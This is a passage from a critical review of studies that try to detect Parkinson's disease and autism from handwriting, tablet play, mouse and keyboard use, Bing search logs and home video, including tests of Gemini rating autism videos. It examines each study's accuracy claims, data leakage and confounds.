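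Only four of the 30 studies explicitly kept all of each person's data on the same side of the split between training and test data. The three main datasets contain at least eight drawings or writing samples from each person, and a model trained on some of a person's samples can do well on the rest without having learned much about Parkinson's. For the other 26 studies, a reader cannot tell how accurate the models would be on new people.

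One of Gorce and Jacquier-Bret's checks suggests that some of it would disappear. They repeated the analysis, leaving out each study in turn. Accuracy changed most when they removed one of the four careful studies, rising from 93.2% to 94.0%, so that study's results must have been lower than most. But this is only one study, and its models may have been worse.

Confusion between drawings and people affects subject counts as well as data splits. The review lists 264 subjects for one study of NewHandPD, although the dataset has 66 people with four spirals each. It lists 204 subjects for two studies of another drawing dataset, while other studies list 55 people for it. Someone apparently counted drawings as people, as happened with the walks in the PhysioNet gait data.

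Gorce and Jacquier-Bret rated every study at high risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Almost none of the studies tested their models on an independent group. When a study had tried several models on the same data, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret used the best one, which they acknowledge may have made the results too optimistic. The highest scores did not come from the largest datasets. *Parkinson’s Disease Detection through Offline Handwriting Analysis* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a small dataset and 94.7% on a larger one.

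Small or shaky writing also occurs in essential tremor, dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) and other forms of parkinsonism. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret therefore warn that models trained only on Parkinson's patients and healthy people may wrongly flag people with these disorders as having Parkinson's.

Handwriting is also a fairly weak guide to how far Parkinson's has progressed. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Handwriting in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (2020), models that sorted patients by stage had a kappa of 0.36 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

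### Handwriting and tablet play in autism

Autism has no equivalent of micrographia, and research on autistic people's handwriting is thin. *Handwriting in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Handle, Feldin and Pilacinski, 2022) found that many studies were too small to detect the differences they were meant to find. For *The potential of evaluating shape drawing using machine learning* (2025), Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues recruited a larger group, 133 five-year-olds from the general population, who drew two triangles, a square and a sun. Their model was meant to predict which children had strong autistic traits, not which had an autism diagnosis.

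Tablet games have attracted more attention because even children too young to write will play them. In *Toward the Autism Motor Signature*, Anzulewicz, Sobota and Delafield-Butt (2016) had 37 autistic children and 45 typically developing children aged 3 to 6 play two iPad games. In one, the children shared food among four cartoon characters, and in the other they coloured in a picture. The touch screen and motion sensors recorded their movements, from which the researchers calculated 262 features. The autistic children tended to touch the screen harder and make faster, larger gestures.

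The paper's abstract says that the models identified autism "with up to 93% accuracy", but the figure is an AUC of 0.93. At one threshold, the colouring game gave a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85%, which works out at about 84% accuracy. Later publications, including *How Technology Advances Research and Practice in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, have repeated the 93% figure. The study also had three times as many features as children, and it recruited the autistic children from therapy centres and the others from kindergartens.

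The pattern may not hold across ages. *How Technology Advances Research and Practice in Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes another analysis of 37 autistic and 45 other children. Autistic children under five swiped faster than their peers, while those over five swiped more slowly. A model that treats fast swipes as a sign of autism would then make errors on older children.

The same research programme later ran a much better test, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Identification of Autism Using a Smart Tablet Serious Game* (Delafield-Butt, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained their models on an earlier group of 767 children, then tested them on new children in Scotland and Sweden. A separate trials unit compared the results with the children's diagnoses. The final analysis covered 694 children, of whom 185 were autistic, 331 were typically developing and 178 had other developmental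 conditions.

| Test, autistic against typically developing children | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial algorithm | 28.7% | 46.8% | 0.670 |
| Four research models, range | 60.5–80.0% | 59.5–84.0% | 0.763–0.817 |
| Parents' questionnaire alone | 62.5% | 100% | 0.963 |
| Questionnaire plus research model, range | 90.4–95.2% | 88.2–94.7% | 0.968–0.979 |

At its chosen threshold, the commercial algorithm flagged 29% of the autistic children and 53% of the typically developing ones. The research models did much better, but none came close to the earlier AUC of 0.93. A 25-question parent questionnaire separated the groups better than any model of the child's play, and adding the game raised its AUC by less than 0.02. The game did help find more autistic children at the researchers' thresholds, although only some families had completed the questionnaire.

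These figures leave out the 178 children with other conditions, who may be hard to tell apart from autistic children. In *Motor organisation of social play in children with autism*, Clark, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared how 372 autistic children, 64 children with other developmental conditions and 441 children without known problems played the food-sharing game. In five minutes, the typical autistic child made 60 swipes to deliver food, compared with 58.5 for the typical child with another condition and 74 for the typical child without known problems. Both groups with a diagnosis also moved food from plate to plate more often than children without known problems, but these moves increased with age only among the autistic children.

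Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that 87% of autistic children are at risk of motor difficulties, but Anzulewicz and colleagues warn that the "motor signature" of autism may overlap with developmental coordination disorder and ADHD. Poor handwriting can also point to other conditions. Dysgraphia, a difficulty with writing itself, resembles developmental coordination disorder in some ways and often accompanies dyslexia, according to *Dysgraphia detection through machine learning*. *Extending the Spectrum of Dysgraphia* reports that up to 25% of schoolchildren never master handwriting, so a school that took bad handwriting as a sign of autism would flag many children who are not autistic.

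## Can ordinary use of a mouse and keyboard reveal a condition?

Moving a mouse uses some of the same hand movements as drawing a spiral on a tablet. People know they are taking a test when they draw the spiral, but a web page can record mouse movements during ordinary browsing. A short program in the page records the cursor's position over time, clicks, scrolling, and when keys are pressed and released. Websites already use such data to improve layouts, rank search results and catch fraud.

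People often leave a hand on the mouse while they read, so a rest tremor can appear in the recording as a back-and-forth cursor movement of a few pixels. A tremor of 5 cycles per second reverses the cursor's direction ten times a second, so a program that checks the cursor's position only twice a second cannot detect the rhythm.

In *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection*, Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues (2019) asked people to click on a series of targets. People with parkinsonism reached lower peak speeds, paused more and held the button down for longer than volunteers of the same age. But people with ataxia, a loss of coordination, also paused more and held the button down for longer. On a keyboard, the usual measures are hold time, from pressing a key to releasing it, and flight time, from one key press to the next.

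### Guessing who has Parkinson's from search logs

The largest studies come from Microsoft, which logs how people use its search engine, Bing. The logs contain no diagnoses, so the researchers had to use people's searches to guess who had a condition.

White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, studied 31,321,773 people in the United States who had searched for possible symptoms of Parkinson's over 18 months. They looked for first-person statements such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons" and excluded people who seemed to be asking about a relative. They counted the remaining 703 people as having Parkinson's and everyone else as not having it.

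Their classifier used cursor movements and scrolling, but also searches for symptoms, repeated searches and clicks, and risk factors such as age and sex, which Bing's software had inferred. In ten-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.936 with 18 months of data and 0.815 with six months.

Mouse movement accounts for only part of the result. The two most influential features were the time between repeated searches and the share of searches that were repeats. These could reflect memory problems, or just a persistent interest in one subject. The next most influential were the number and frequency of tremor-like cursor movements.

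With so few people in the Parkinson's group, even a low false positive rate (the share of everyone else whom the classifier flags) produces an enormous number of flags:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Flagged in the Parkinson's group | Flagged among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.1% | 584 | 3,132,107 |
| 1% | 42.0% | 295 | 313,211 |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 243 | 31,321 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, only about one in 1,060 flagged people belonged to the Parkinson's group, though some of the others must also have had the disease. *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from interactions with a search engine* (Allerhand, Youngmann and colleagues, 2018) puts its prevalence at 0.3% of the general population, which would mean about 94,000 cases among the 31 million people. The classifier learned to recognise people who mention their diagnosis in searches, from data that labelled nearly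 all other patients as healthy.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence that the movements matter. Among people who had searched for tremors, White and colleagues tried to distinguish 309 who reported Parkinson's from 307 who reported essential tremor. Both groups had reported a diagnosis, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising people who report one. The AUC was 0.92, and it fell most when the researchers removed the movement features.

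Allerhand and colleagues used a more closely matched comparison group. They compared 281 Bing users who had typed phrases such as "I have Parkinson" with 163 who had typed that their husband or wife had it. Spouses tend to be similar in age and living circumstances, and these spouses were also interested in the disease.

Experts designed some of the features, such as the cursor's speed, its left-right shakes and the time before a person first did anything on the results page. The rest came from a neural network that the researchers trained to predict the position and time of the next cursor reading, without data on who had Parkinson's. They used the network's internal values as a summary of each session. A second model used all the features to score each session, and the share of a person's sessions that scored above 0.5 determined how that person was classified.

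The AUC was 0.92 with all the features, 0.87 with only the experts' features and 0.83 with only the network's. Allerhand and colleagues kept each person's sessions together when they split the data.

But comparing patients with their spouses creates its own bias. As Allerhand and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups usually differ in sex, so any difference between how men and women use a mouse could help the model tell them apart. Patients and spouses may also search for different things at different times. The features included the hour of the day, the number of words in the query and the number of spelling mistakes, none of which directly measures movement.

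### Does the cursor really show tremor?

White and Horvitz (2019), in *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, tested whether the tremor-like movements in Bing's logs came from actual tremors, using data from more than 19 million users over 17 days. The logs recorded the cursor's position each time it had moved 10 pixels, about 2.5 millimetres on a standard screen, so they did not capture smaller tremors. White and Horvitz looked for movements of no more than 15 pixels in one direction followed immediately by a movement back, at 1 to 15 cycles per second.

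About 2.7 million users (14.3%) made at least one movement with two or more of these oscillations, a far higher share than have a tremor disorder. In a comparison covering 8.3 million users, 66% of the 857 people who had searched for tremors made such a movement, but so did 33% of everyone else. The difference is real, but these movements are too common among other users to help much in deciding whether a particular person has a tremor.

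The frequency of the movements fits the medical evidence better. People who reported a Parkinson's diagnosis had more movements than expected at 3 to 7 cycles per second, and people who reported essential tremor had more at 4 to 10. These ranges agree fairly well with clinical measurements, but they overlap so much that frequency alone would often fail to distinguish the two conditions.

White and Horvitz also paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to click on 25 targets and then asked whether they had hand tremors. The program detected tremor-like movements in 49 of the 67 who said they did (73.1%) and 32 of the other 933 (3.4%). This test separated the two groups much more clearly than the search logs did. One reason may be that the task took only about two minutes, whereas people without tremors have many more chances to make a tremor-like movement during 17 days of browsing.

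This experiment is good evidence that mouse movements can reveal tremor, but it cannot show whether they can reveal Parkinson's, because only about two participants reported having it. Many things cause tremors, including tiredness and alcohol withdrawal, and some people with Parkinson's have no tremor. White and Horvitz concluded that search logs were "unlikely to be sufficiently discriminative for diagnostic inferences on their own".

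### Screening 1.5 million people

Youngmann, Allerhand and colleagues (2019), in *A machine learning algorithm successfully screens for Parkinson’s in web users*, ran a classifier on people who had not asked for a test. They trained it on 281 patients and 163 spouses, selected in the same way as before, and reported an AUC of 0.93. They then applied it to 1,490,987 Bing users who had given an age over 40, and it flagged 17,843 of them (1.2%).

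The researchers used the text of people's searches to help sort them into groups, but not to flag anyone. (A later review, *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, wrongly describes the classifier as analysing that text.) Among the most informative features were the time before a person first interacted with the results page and the average time between cursor readings. Both might reveal slow movement, but they would also be higher for someone who reads slowly.

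Youngmann and colleagues estimated that 25% of flagged people had Parkinson's. No doctor examined anyone to check this. They calculated the figure as follows:

1. They assumed that 0.75% of people in this age group have Parkinson's, which would be about 11,180 of the 1,490,987.
2. Their results on the patients suggested a sensitivity of 45%, so the classifier would flag about 5,030 of them.
3. Their results on the spouses suggested a false positive rate of 1%, so it would also flag about 14,800 of the people without Parkinson's.
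4. About 5,030 of the 19,830 flagged people, or 25%, would then have the disease.

One per cent of 163 spouses is one or two people, a very small basis for predicting errors among 1.5 million. The total number of flags cannot confirm the estimate either. Even if nobody in the group had Parkinson's, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 14,900 flags, not many fewer than the 17,843 that Youngmann and colleagues found.

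The total shows that the false positive rate in this population was no higher than about 1.2%, so the main uncertainty is sensitivity. About 28% of the flags were correct if the classifier caught 45% of people with Parkinson's, but only about 13% were if it caught 20%. Some of the correct flags would have been for people who already knew they had Parkinson's, because Youngmann and colleagues did not exclude them from the general population.

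To check the classifier without diagnoses, they tested groups in which they expected more people to have the disease:

| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General population over 40 | 1,490,987 | 17,843 (1.2%) |
| Searched repeatedly for terms related to Parkinson's, such as its treatment | 804 | 518 (64.4%) |
| Over 40 and reported a possible early symptom or a sibling with Parkinson's | 1,064 | 57 (5.4%) |

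A working classifier would produce this pattern, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. But 64.4% is too high for a classifier with an estimated sensitivity of 45%, which should flag only about 45% of a group even if everyone in it has Parkinson's. Perhaps the patients in this group were more ill than those in the training data and so easier to recognise. The classifier may also have responded to something else these people had in common, such as old age.

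The 5.4% could have other explanations too. People could qualify for this group through symptoms such as depression and daytime sleepiness, either of which could make someone slower with a mouse. The group may also have been older than the general population, which included everyone over 40.

Youngmann and colleagues then looked for signs that the flagged people were getting worse. For each person, they took the tenth of searches with the lowest Parkinson's scores and fitted a line to those scores over time. The scores rose faster among flagged people than among the rest, and about as fast as among the self-declared patients.

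This support is weaker than it sounds, because worsening was measured by the classifier's own score. People whose scores were rising would have had more searches above the threshold, which made them more likely to be flagged. The data also covered only 16 months, a short time for a disease that develops over many years.

Together, the Microsoft studies make it likely that people who say they have Parkinson's use a mouse differently, on average, from people who do not. They cannot show how many flagged people have the disease, or whether the method finds it before a doctor does. The patients in the training data already knew their diagnosis, and some were probably taking drugs that affect their movement. Youngmann and colleagues thought it likely that some had other forms of parkinsonism. To settle these questions, the researchers would have had to examine both people the classifier flagged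 and people it cleared. They could not do that because they had deliberately not tried to identify anyone.

### Tracing and clicking tests

In an active test, researchers can ask participants about their health. *Parkinson Disease Recognition Using a Gamified Website* (Parab, Boster and Washington, 2023) reports a test of 31 people, recruited mainly through a Parkinson's association in Hawaii. Thirteen said they had Parkinson's. Participants traced a straight line, a wave and a spiral with the cursor, and pressed keys when prompted. The best model averaged 74% accuracy over 20 random splits of the data. Each split tested the model on only six or seven people, so one mistake changed that split's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

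The people with Parkinson's tended to trace the wave and the spiral faster but less accurately than the others. This is surprising because slowness is a defining symptom of the disease. They may have put speed ahead of accuracy, in which case a model built to associate Parkinson's with slow movement would have misclassified them.

In *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data* (2026), Zawad, Tumpa and colleagues had 261 people trace the same three shapes. Of these, 73 said they had Parkinson's, 155 said they did not and 33 suspected they had it. The website recorded the cursor's position every half second, too slowly to capture a tremor's rhythm. The models worked from images of the traces, from measurements such as the time taken, or from both.

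In the main experiment, Zawad and colleagues trained models on people who suspected they had Parkinson's and tested them on people who reported a diagnosis. They wanted to know whether these uncertain labels could be useful where neurologists are scarce. The best model had a sensitivity of 59.6% and a specificity of 96.9%. When they trained and tested models on people who reported a diagnosis, using five-fold cross-validation, the best figures were 83.6% sensitivity and 95.6% specificity.

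Zawad and colleagues also trained models on the people with a reported diagnosis and tested them on those who only suspected one. The best model flagged all 33, even though they say some may have had no movement disorder. The model may have been responding to something other than Parkinson's, such as age. People in their sixties made up 27 of the 33 who suspected Parkinson's and 46 of the 73 who reported it, but only 53 of the 155 without it.

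The two groups in this sample also differed in the type of computer they used. Of the 73 people with Parkinson's, 28 used a Mac, compared with 7 of the 155 without it. Flagging every Mac user, without looking at the traces, would give a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 95%. The models could have picked up some of this difference, because each image had the dimensions of the participant's screen.

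*Quantifying device type and handedness biases* (Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 251 people from the same project. One model flagged Windows users about half as often as Mac users. An accurate model would also flag more Mac users if more of them had Parkinson's, so this difference alone doesn't prove bias. But after the researchers adjusted the data to balance the racial groups, device type became one of the model's most important features. A model that relies on device type would make systematic errors in a population where Mac users are no more likely than anyone else to have Parkinson's.

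The participants' answers may not be entirely reliable either. In the 2026 study, 29% of people said they were left-handed, compared with at most 11% in any group that Gajos and colleagues tested in the clinic. The sample may have been unusual, or some people may have filled in the form carelessly. Carelessness would be a serious problem because the same form asked participants whether they had Parkinson's.

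Gajos and colleagues used more reliable diagnoses, made by neurologists at a Boston hospital. Their clicking test, Hevelius, usually took two to six minutes and measured each person's movements in 32 ways. It identified 91.3% of the 46 people with parkinsonism and correctly classified all 29 healthy people as healthy. But the patients were 66 years old on average, and the healthy people were 26. The researchers adjusted every measurement for age, using results from 229,017 online volunteers, but warned that any remaining effect of age could have inflated the accuracy.

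Hevelius could also distinguish parkinsonism from ataxia fairly well, with a sensitivity of 85% for ataxia and a specificity of 91%, but this took a model trained for the purpose. In *Real-life ankle submovements and computer mouse use reflect patient-reported function*, the Hevelius model that best estimated the severity of ataxia had been trained to estimate the severity of Parkinson's. *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* found that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, also did worse than healthy people on a clicking task. A poor result is therefore a sign of impaired movement in general rather than Parkinson's in particular.

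### The timing of keystrokes

One of the more careful tests of whether ordinary computer use can reveal Parkinson's used typing. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson’s disease*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016) introduced neuroQWERTY, a method based on how long each key is held down. The program divides typing into 90-second windows and ignores any with fewer than 30 keystrokes. It reduces the hold times in each remaining window to seven numbers, most of which describe how the times vary, and a set of models turns these numbers into a score. The person's result is the average score across those windows.

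Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson’s Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, tested the method on 25 people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's and 27 healthy people. They had trained the models on 31 other people, who had copied out a text in a clinic. The new participants did a similar task, then used their own laptops at home for about a week while a program recorded the timing of their keystrokes but not which letters they typed.

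The two groups were similar in age, sex and daily typing, so these factors could explain little of the difference between them. Most of the patients had not yet started treatment, and the few who had were taking a drug with little effect on movement. They were therefore closer to the people a screening tool should find than patients in most other studies are.

*High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* (Adams, 2017) reported far better results from 103 people, 32 of them with mild Parkinson's, who typed over an extended period. The accuracy figures for that study come from *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology*.

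| Test | People with and without the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, Zawad and colleagues, cross-validation | 73 and 155 | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| Clicking, Gajos and colleagues | 46 and 29 | 91.3% | 100% |
| Typing, Adams | 32 and 71 | 96% | 97% |
| Typing in a clinic, Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues | 25 and 27 | 77% | 72% |
| Typing at home, Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues | 25 and 27 | 73% | 69% |

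The neuroQWERTY figures are the lowest in the table, but they deserve the most weight in judging passive screening. The patients had early Parkinson's and were well matched with the healthy participants, the model was trained on other people, and the home results came from everyday typing. The AUC was 0.83 in the clinic and 0.76 at home. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 52 participants, but everyday typing seems to carry some information about early Parkinson's. That information seems too weak to determine whether a particular person has the disease. At the threshold used at home, the method missed about a quarter of the patients and flagged nearly a third of the healthy people.

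The participants agreed to install the software, and the researchers encouraged them to type for at least 15 minutes a day. A website can record only what a visitor types on its own pages, which may be a few words at a time. Many visits would not include 30 keystrokes within any 90-second window. A company that provides email or word processing could collect much more.

### Mouse and keyboard use in autism

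None of these mouse and keyboard studies tried to identify autistic people, so good results for Parkinson's are no reason to think that the same methods would work for autism. Parkinson's causes tremor and slowness, which researchers can look for in cursor movements, but autism has no established equivalent.

The nearest evidence comes from the tablet games, where models did much worse in the large test in Scotland and Sweden than in the first small study. The children in those studies were playing a set game on a touch screen. An adult browsing the web moves differently and pauses for different reasons, so even the weaker results may not apply. A convincing study of mouse use would need autistic adults with confirmed diagnoses and a comparison group that included people with other developmental conditions.

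## How well can home video identify autism or Parkinson's?

Unlike cursor movements, a video of a child at play can show much of what a clinician looks for when assessing autism, including eye contact, speech and responses to other people. A webcam can also record some of the movements that neurologists check for signs of Parkinson's. Many families already own a phone or laptop with a camera.

Researchers have tried three ways of identifying autism from such a recording. In the oldest, people watch the video and rate the child's behaviour, and a statistical model combines their ratings. In another, software measures movement, gaze and speech directly. In the newest, a multimodal language model (a general-purpose system, such as Google's Gemini, that accepts video and sound as well as text) either rates the behaviour or judges directly whether the child has autism.

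### People rate the behaviour

A full autism assessment produces dozens of scores, but Dennis Wall's research group trained models on thousands of old score sheets and found that they could usually reproduce the diagnosis from between five and twelve scores. Trained professionals had given those scores, so Fusaro, Daniels and colleagues (2014) tested whether untrained people could supply similar ones from a video. For *The Potential of Accelerating Early Detection of Autism through Content Analysis*, they collected 100 public YouTube videos of children aged 1 to 15 for non-clinicians to rate.

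Tariq, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, then tested eight of the group's models on home videos:

1. Parents uploaded a video or sent a link to one on YouTube. It had to last one to five minutes, show the child's face and hands, and include a chance for social contact and an object such as a toy or crayon.
2. Three raters with no training in diagnosing autism watched each video without knowing the diagnosis. They answered 30 multiple-choice questions, and each answer became a score from 0 to 3, with higher scores for stronger signs of autism. This took a median of four minutes, including the viewing.
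3. A model combined the scores. The most accurate one, LR5, uses five of them, covering behaviour such as eye contact, facial expressions and speech patterns. It multiplies each score *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, which gives *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅*x*₅. It then converts *s* into a probability of autism, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is 0.5 when *s* is zero and approaches 1 as *s* grows.
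4. The model produced one verdict from each rater's answers, and the majority decided.

The first set contained videos of 116 autistic children and 46 typically developing children. The LR5 model had a sensitivity of 94.5%, a specificity of 77.4% and an AUC of 0.92. None of the other seven models had a specificity above 55%. One of them classified every child as autistic and was 71.6% accurate, because 71.6% of the children in the set were autistic.

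Picking the best of eight models on one set of videos tends to overstate that model's accuracy, so the second set is a fairer test. Tariq and colleagues collected 66 new videos, half of them of autistic children, and had three new raters assess them. LR5 was again the most accurate model. It correctly classified 29 of the 33 autistic children and 24 of the other 33, an accuracy of 80%, down from 89% on the first set. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.89.

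Many of the mistakes involved predicted probabilities near 0.5. When Tariq and colleagues treated probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 as inconclusive, sensitivity rose to 91.3% and specificity to 88.2%, but this left 26 of the 66 children unclassified.

Videos of the youngest children, for whom early screening matters most, were also hard to rate. The three raters' answers led to the same verdict for only 51% of the videos of children aged two or under.

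The diagnoses came from parents or from the information attached to the YouTube videos. Two clinicians watched 30 of the videos and agreed with the reported diagnosis every time. Their agreement suggests the labels were mostly right, but also that the cases were easy, since specialists can rarely be so sure after two minutes of video. Parents who share a video of their autistic child may well pick one with obvious signs.

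Later work in the same line used paid online workers to rate 50 YouTube videos and reached accuracies of 92% to 98%. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features*, a 2025 comparison described below, reports that the researchers selected only 102 of 1,107 candidates, partly because their answers made the models perform well. The result therefore reflects the performance of hand-picked raters. Accuracy fell to as low as 78% when the researchers hid the children's faces and altered the pitch of their voices to protect their privacy. Human ratings of video are nonetheless in clinical use in Canvas Dx, a device authorised in the US.

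### Software measures the behaviour

Replacing the raters with software makes screening faster and removes disagreements between raters. Kim, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos*, recruited children aged 18 to 48 months through nine South Korean hospitals. An app showed parents how to film three tasks, each about a minute long. The parents called the child's name from out of sight, encouraged the child to copy a clap or a raised arm, and rolled a ball for the child to return.

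For the first task, a speech-recognition program finds when the parent calls. Pose-estimation software locates 17 points on the child's body, and a line through the nose at right angles to the line between the ears shows roughly which way the child is facing. If the child turns towards the parent or answers aloud, the system records the delay. Autistic children took 5.3 seconds on average to respond and typically developing children 3.6, but the standard deviations were 5.7 and 3.3 seconds, so the groups overlapped heavily.

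In the other tasks, the software also estimated how long the child looked away from the parent, moved about without taking part, or was within reach of the parent's hand. The last is an indirect measure, because parents often use touch to regain a child's attention.

A classifier for each task turned the measurements into a score, and the average of a child's scores determined the classification. The AUC was 0.83, accuracy was 75% and sensitivity was 80%, which implies a specificity of about 70%.

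Some of this performance came from each child's age and sex, which the classifiers used along with the video. Without age and sex, the AUC was 0.80. For the name-calling task alone, adding them raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.81. How much they help depends on which children took part, so this gain might not carry over to another group.

The study also included fewer children than the 510 described in its abstract, because 510 is the number of videos. Kim and colleagues enrolled 442 eligible children, and the final test used 104 videos of 90 children. On another 158 videos of poorer quality, the AUC dropped to 0.73. Kim and colleagues call this external validation, but they do not say that the videos came from different hospitals.

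Other teams have reported somewhat higher figures. Natraj, Kojovic and colleagues (2024), in *Video-audio neural network ensemble for comprehensive screening of autism spectrum disorder*, analysed video and audio of partly scripted social interactions with 160 children aged 1 to 5, and reached 82.5% accuracy. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports AUCs from home videos of 0.86 for gaze, 0.78 for facial landmarks and 0.67 for head position, rising to 0.90 for all three together. SenseToKnow, a tablet app, films children while they watch short clips, which gives researchers more control over what each child sees.

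### A language model watches the video

A multimodal language model can answer the raters' questions without training on autism videos. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* (2025) tested seven versions of Gemini on the 50 YouTube videos that the online workers had rated. Half showed autistic children and half showed neurotypical children, all aged 1 to 7. The researchers fed each version's answers into LR5 and also asked each version directly whether the child showed signs of autism.

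With LR5, accuracy rose from 72% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about 15 months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct classifications were 90% accurate. The model took about a minute and cost 11 cents per video, compared with 5 to 10 minutes and $5 to $10 for a human rater.

The paper gives a margin of error of about two percentage points for the 89.6%, but this covers only the variation between five runs on the same videos. If a model is right about 45 of 50 children, its accuracy on similar children could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

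Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than clinicians depended on the model applied to their ratings. With LR5, clinicians' ratings gave 88% accuracy, slightly below Gemini's. With LR10, which uses more of the ratings, clinicians reached 98% and Gemini 87%. One clinician supplied most of the clinicians' ratings, so neither the 88% nor the 98% is a good measure of clinicians in general.

Without sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with LR5 fell sharply to 69%. Its ratings agreed well with people's on language but poorly on repetitive behaviour and narrow interests, which are part of the definition of autism.

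Some of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a five-year-old autistic girl the lowest possible score on every question in all five runs, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. It called another child autistic largely because the child could answer a quiz about capital cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded in its reasoning that a two-year-old showed no signs of autism, then gave the child the most severe rating for social initiation.

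The videos had clear pictures, and the autistic children tended to have pronounced signs. The videos had also been public since at least 2019. If Gemini's training data included some of them or their titles, that would be a form of data leakage.

A harder test produced a much lower score. Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, used 99 videos of 49 autistic and 50 neurotypical children. Some came from YouTube, and some from parents playing a charades-style phone game with their child. Clinical staff recorded the rest at two hospitals in Bangladesh, so not all of these are home videos. Without further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 16 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged 6 of the 50 neurotypical children, an accuracy of 61%. A rule that labelled every child in the phone-game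 videos autistic and every other child neurotypical would have been right 62% of the time.

Honarmand and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 400 other videos, using clinicians' answers to 30 questions about behaviour but not the diagnoses. Its average agreement with clinicians on those questions rose from a weighted kappa of 0.40 to 0.56. When asked directly whether each child was autistic, it also identified more of the autistic children than before, 31 of the 49, but now wrongly flagged 10 of the others.

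The best results came from using the fine-tuned model only to rate the videos, then using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the diagnosis from its answers. Accuracy was 77% and the AUC was 0.86. Honarmand and colleagues describe this as statistically equivalent to using clinicians' answers, because the difference was not significant. But a test on 99 children could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result does not show that the two are equally good.

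Clinicians who judged the same videos directly were right for 70% of the children. Either many of these children were hard to judge, or a clip of about 90 seconds often does not show enough, a problem that a better model could not fix.

### Why the scores differ

| Test | Children tested | Ages | Source of diagnosis | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues, first set | 116 autistic, 46 typically developing | Average 4 years 10 months and 2 years 11 months | Mostly parents | 89% | 0.92 |
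| Tariq and colleagues, second set | 33 autistic, 33 not | Average 4 years 5 months and 3 years 11 months | Mostly parents | 80% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with LR5, YouTube videos | 25 autistic, 25 neurotypical | 1 to 7 years | Parents | 90% | 0.96 |
| Kim and colleagues | 90 in total | 18 to 48 months | Standard autism assessments | 75% | 0.83 |
| Honarmand and colleagues, fine-tuned model with random forest | 49 autistic, 50 neurotypical | Not given | Study records | 77% | 0.86 |

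The Korean study recruited more children than the others and used better diagnoses, yet its accuracy of 75% is the lowest in the table. Chance could explain part of the gap. With 90 children, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with the 80% from Tariq and colleagues' second set but harder to reconcile with 89% or 90%.

Kim and colleagues included typically developing children only if they passed every screening test, had no language delay and had no parent or sibling with autism. These criteria should have made autism easier to identify, so the comparison group cannot explain the lower score.

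The autistic children in Kim and colleagues' study were probably harder to recognise than those in the YouTube videos. They were recruited through hospitals and had met a cutoff on a standard assessment, which would include milder cases. The autistic children whom the software missed had milder symptoms than those it identified. Parents in this study also filmed set tasks, so they could not choose a revealing moment from months of family videos.

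Age may have contributed too, because some signs of autism are difficult to see in a toddler who has barely begun to talk. In Tariq and colleagues' first set, the autistic children were almost two years older than the others. LR5's weights were already fixed, so they could not have been fitted to this age gap, but the raters were still comparing children at different stages of development.

The Korean software also ignored most of what the children said. It used speech to time calls and replies, while human raters and Gemini could judge how a child spoke. Gemini was much less accurate without sound, which suggests that this limitation made the Korean software much less accurate too.

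The clearest evidence that the choice of videos matters comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Its direct verdicts were 90% accurate on the 50 YouTube videos and 61% accurate on Honarmand and colleagues' 99. The instructions differed somewhat, but a gap of 29 points is more than small changes in wording would normally explain. (Honarmand and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity, 16 of 49, to the earlier study as well. That cannot be right, since a model that missed two-thirds of the autistic children in a half-autistic group could not be 90% accurate.)

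All five tests left out children with other developmental conditions, so the results don't show how well video can separate autism from a language delay or ADHD. Honarmand and colleagues used 144 videos of children with other diagnoses to train their model and choose between versions of it, but did not include them in the final test.

### Parkinson's tests by webcam

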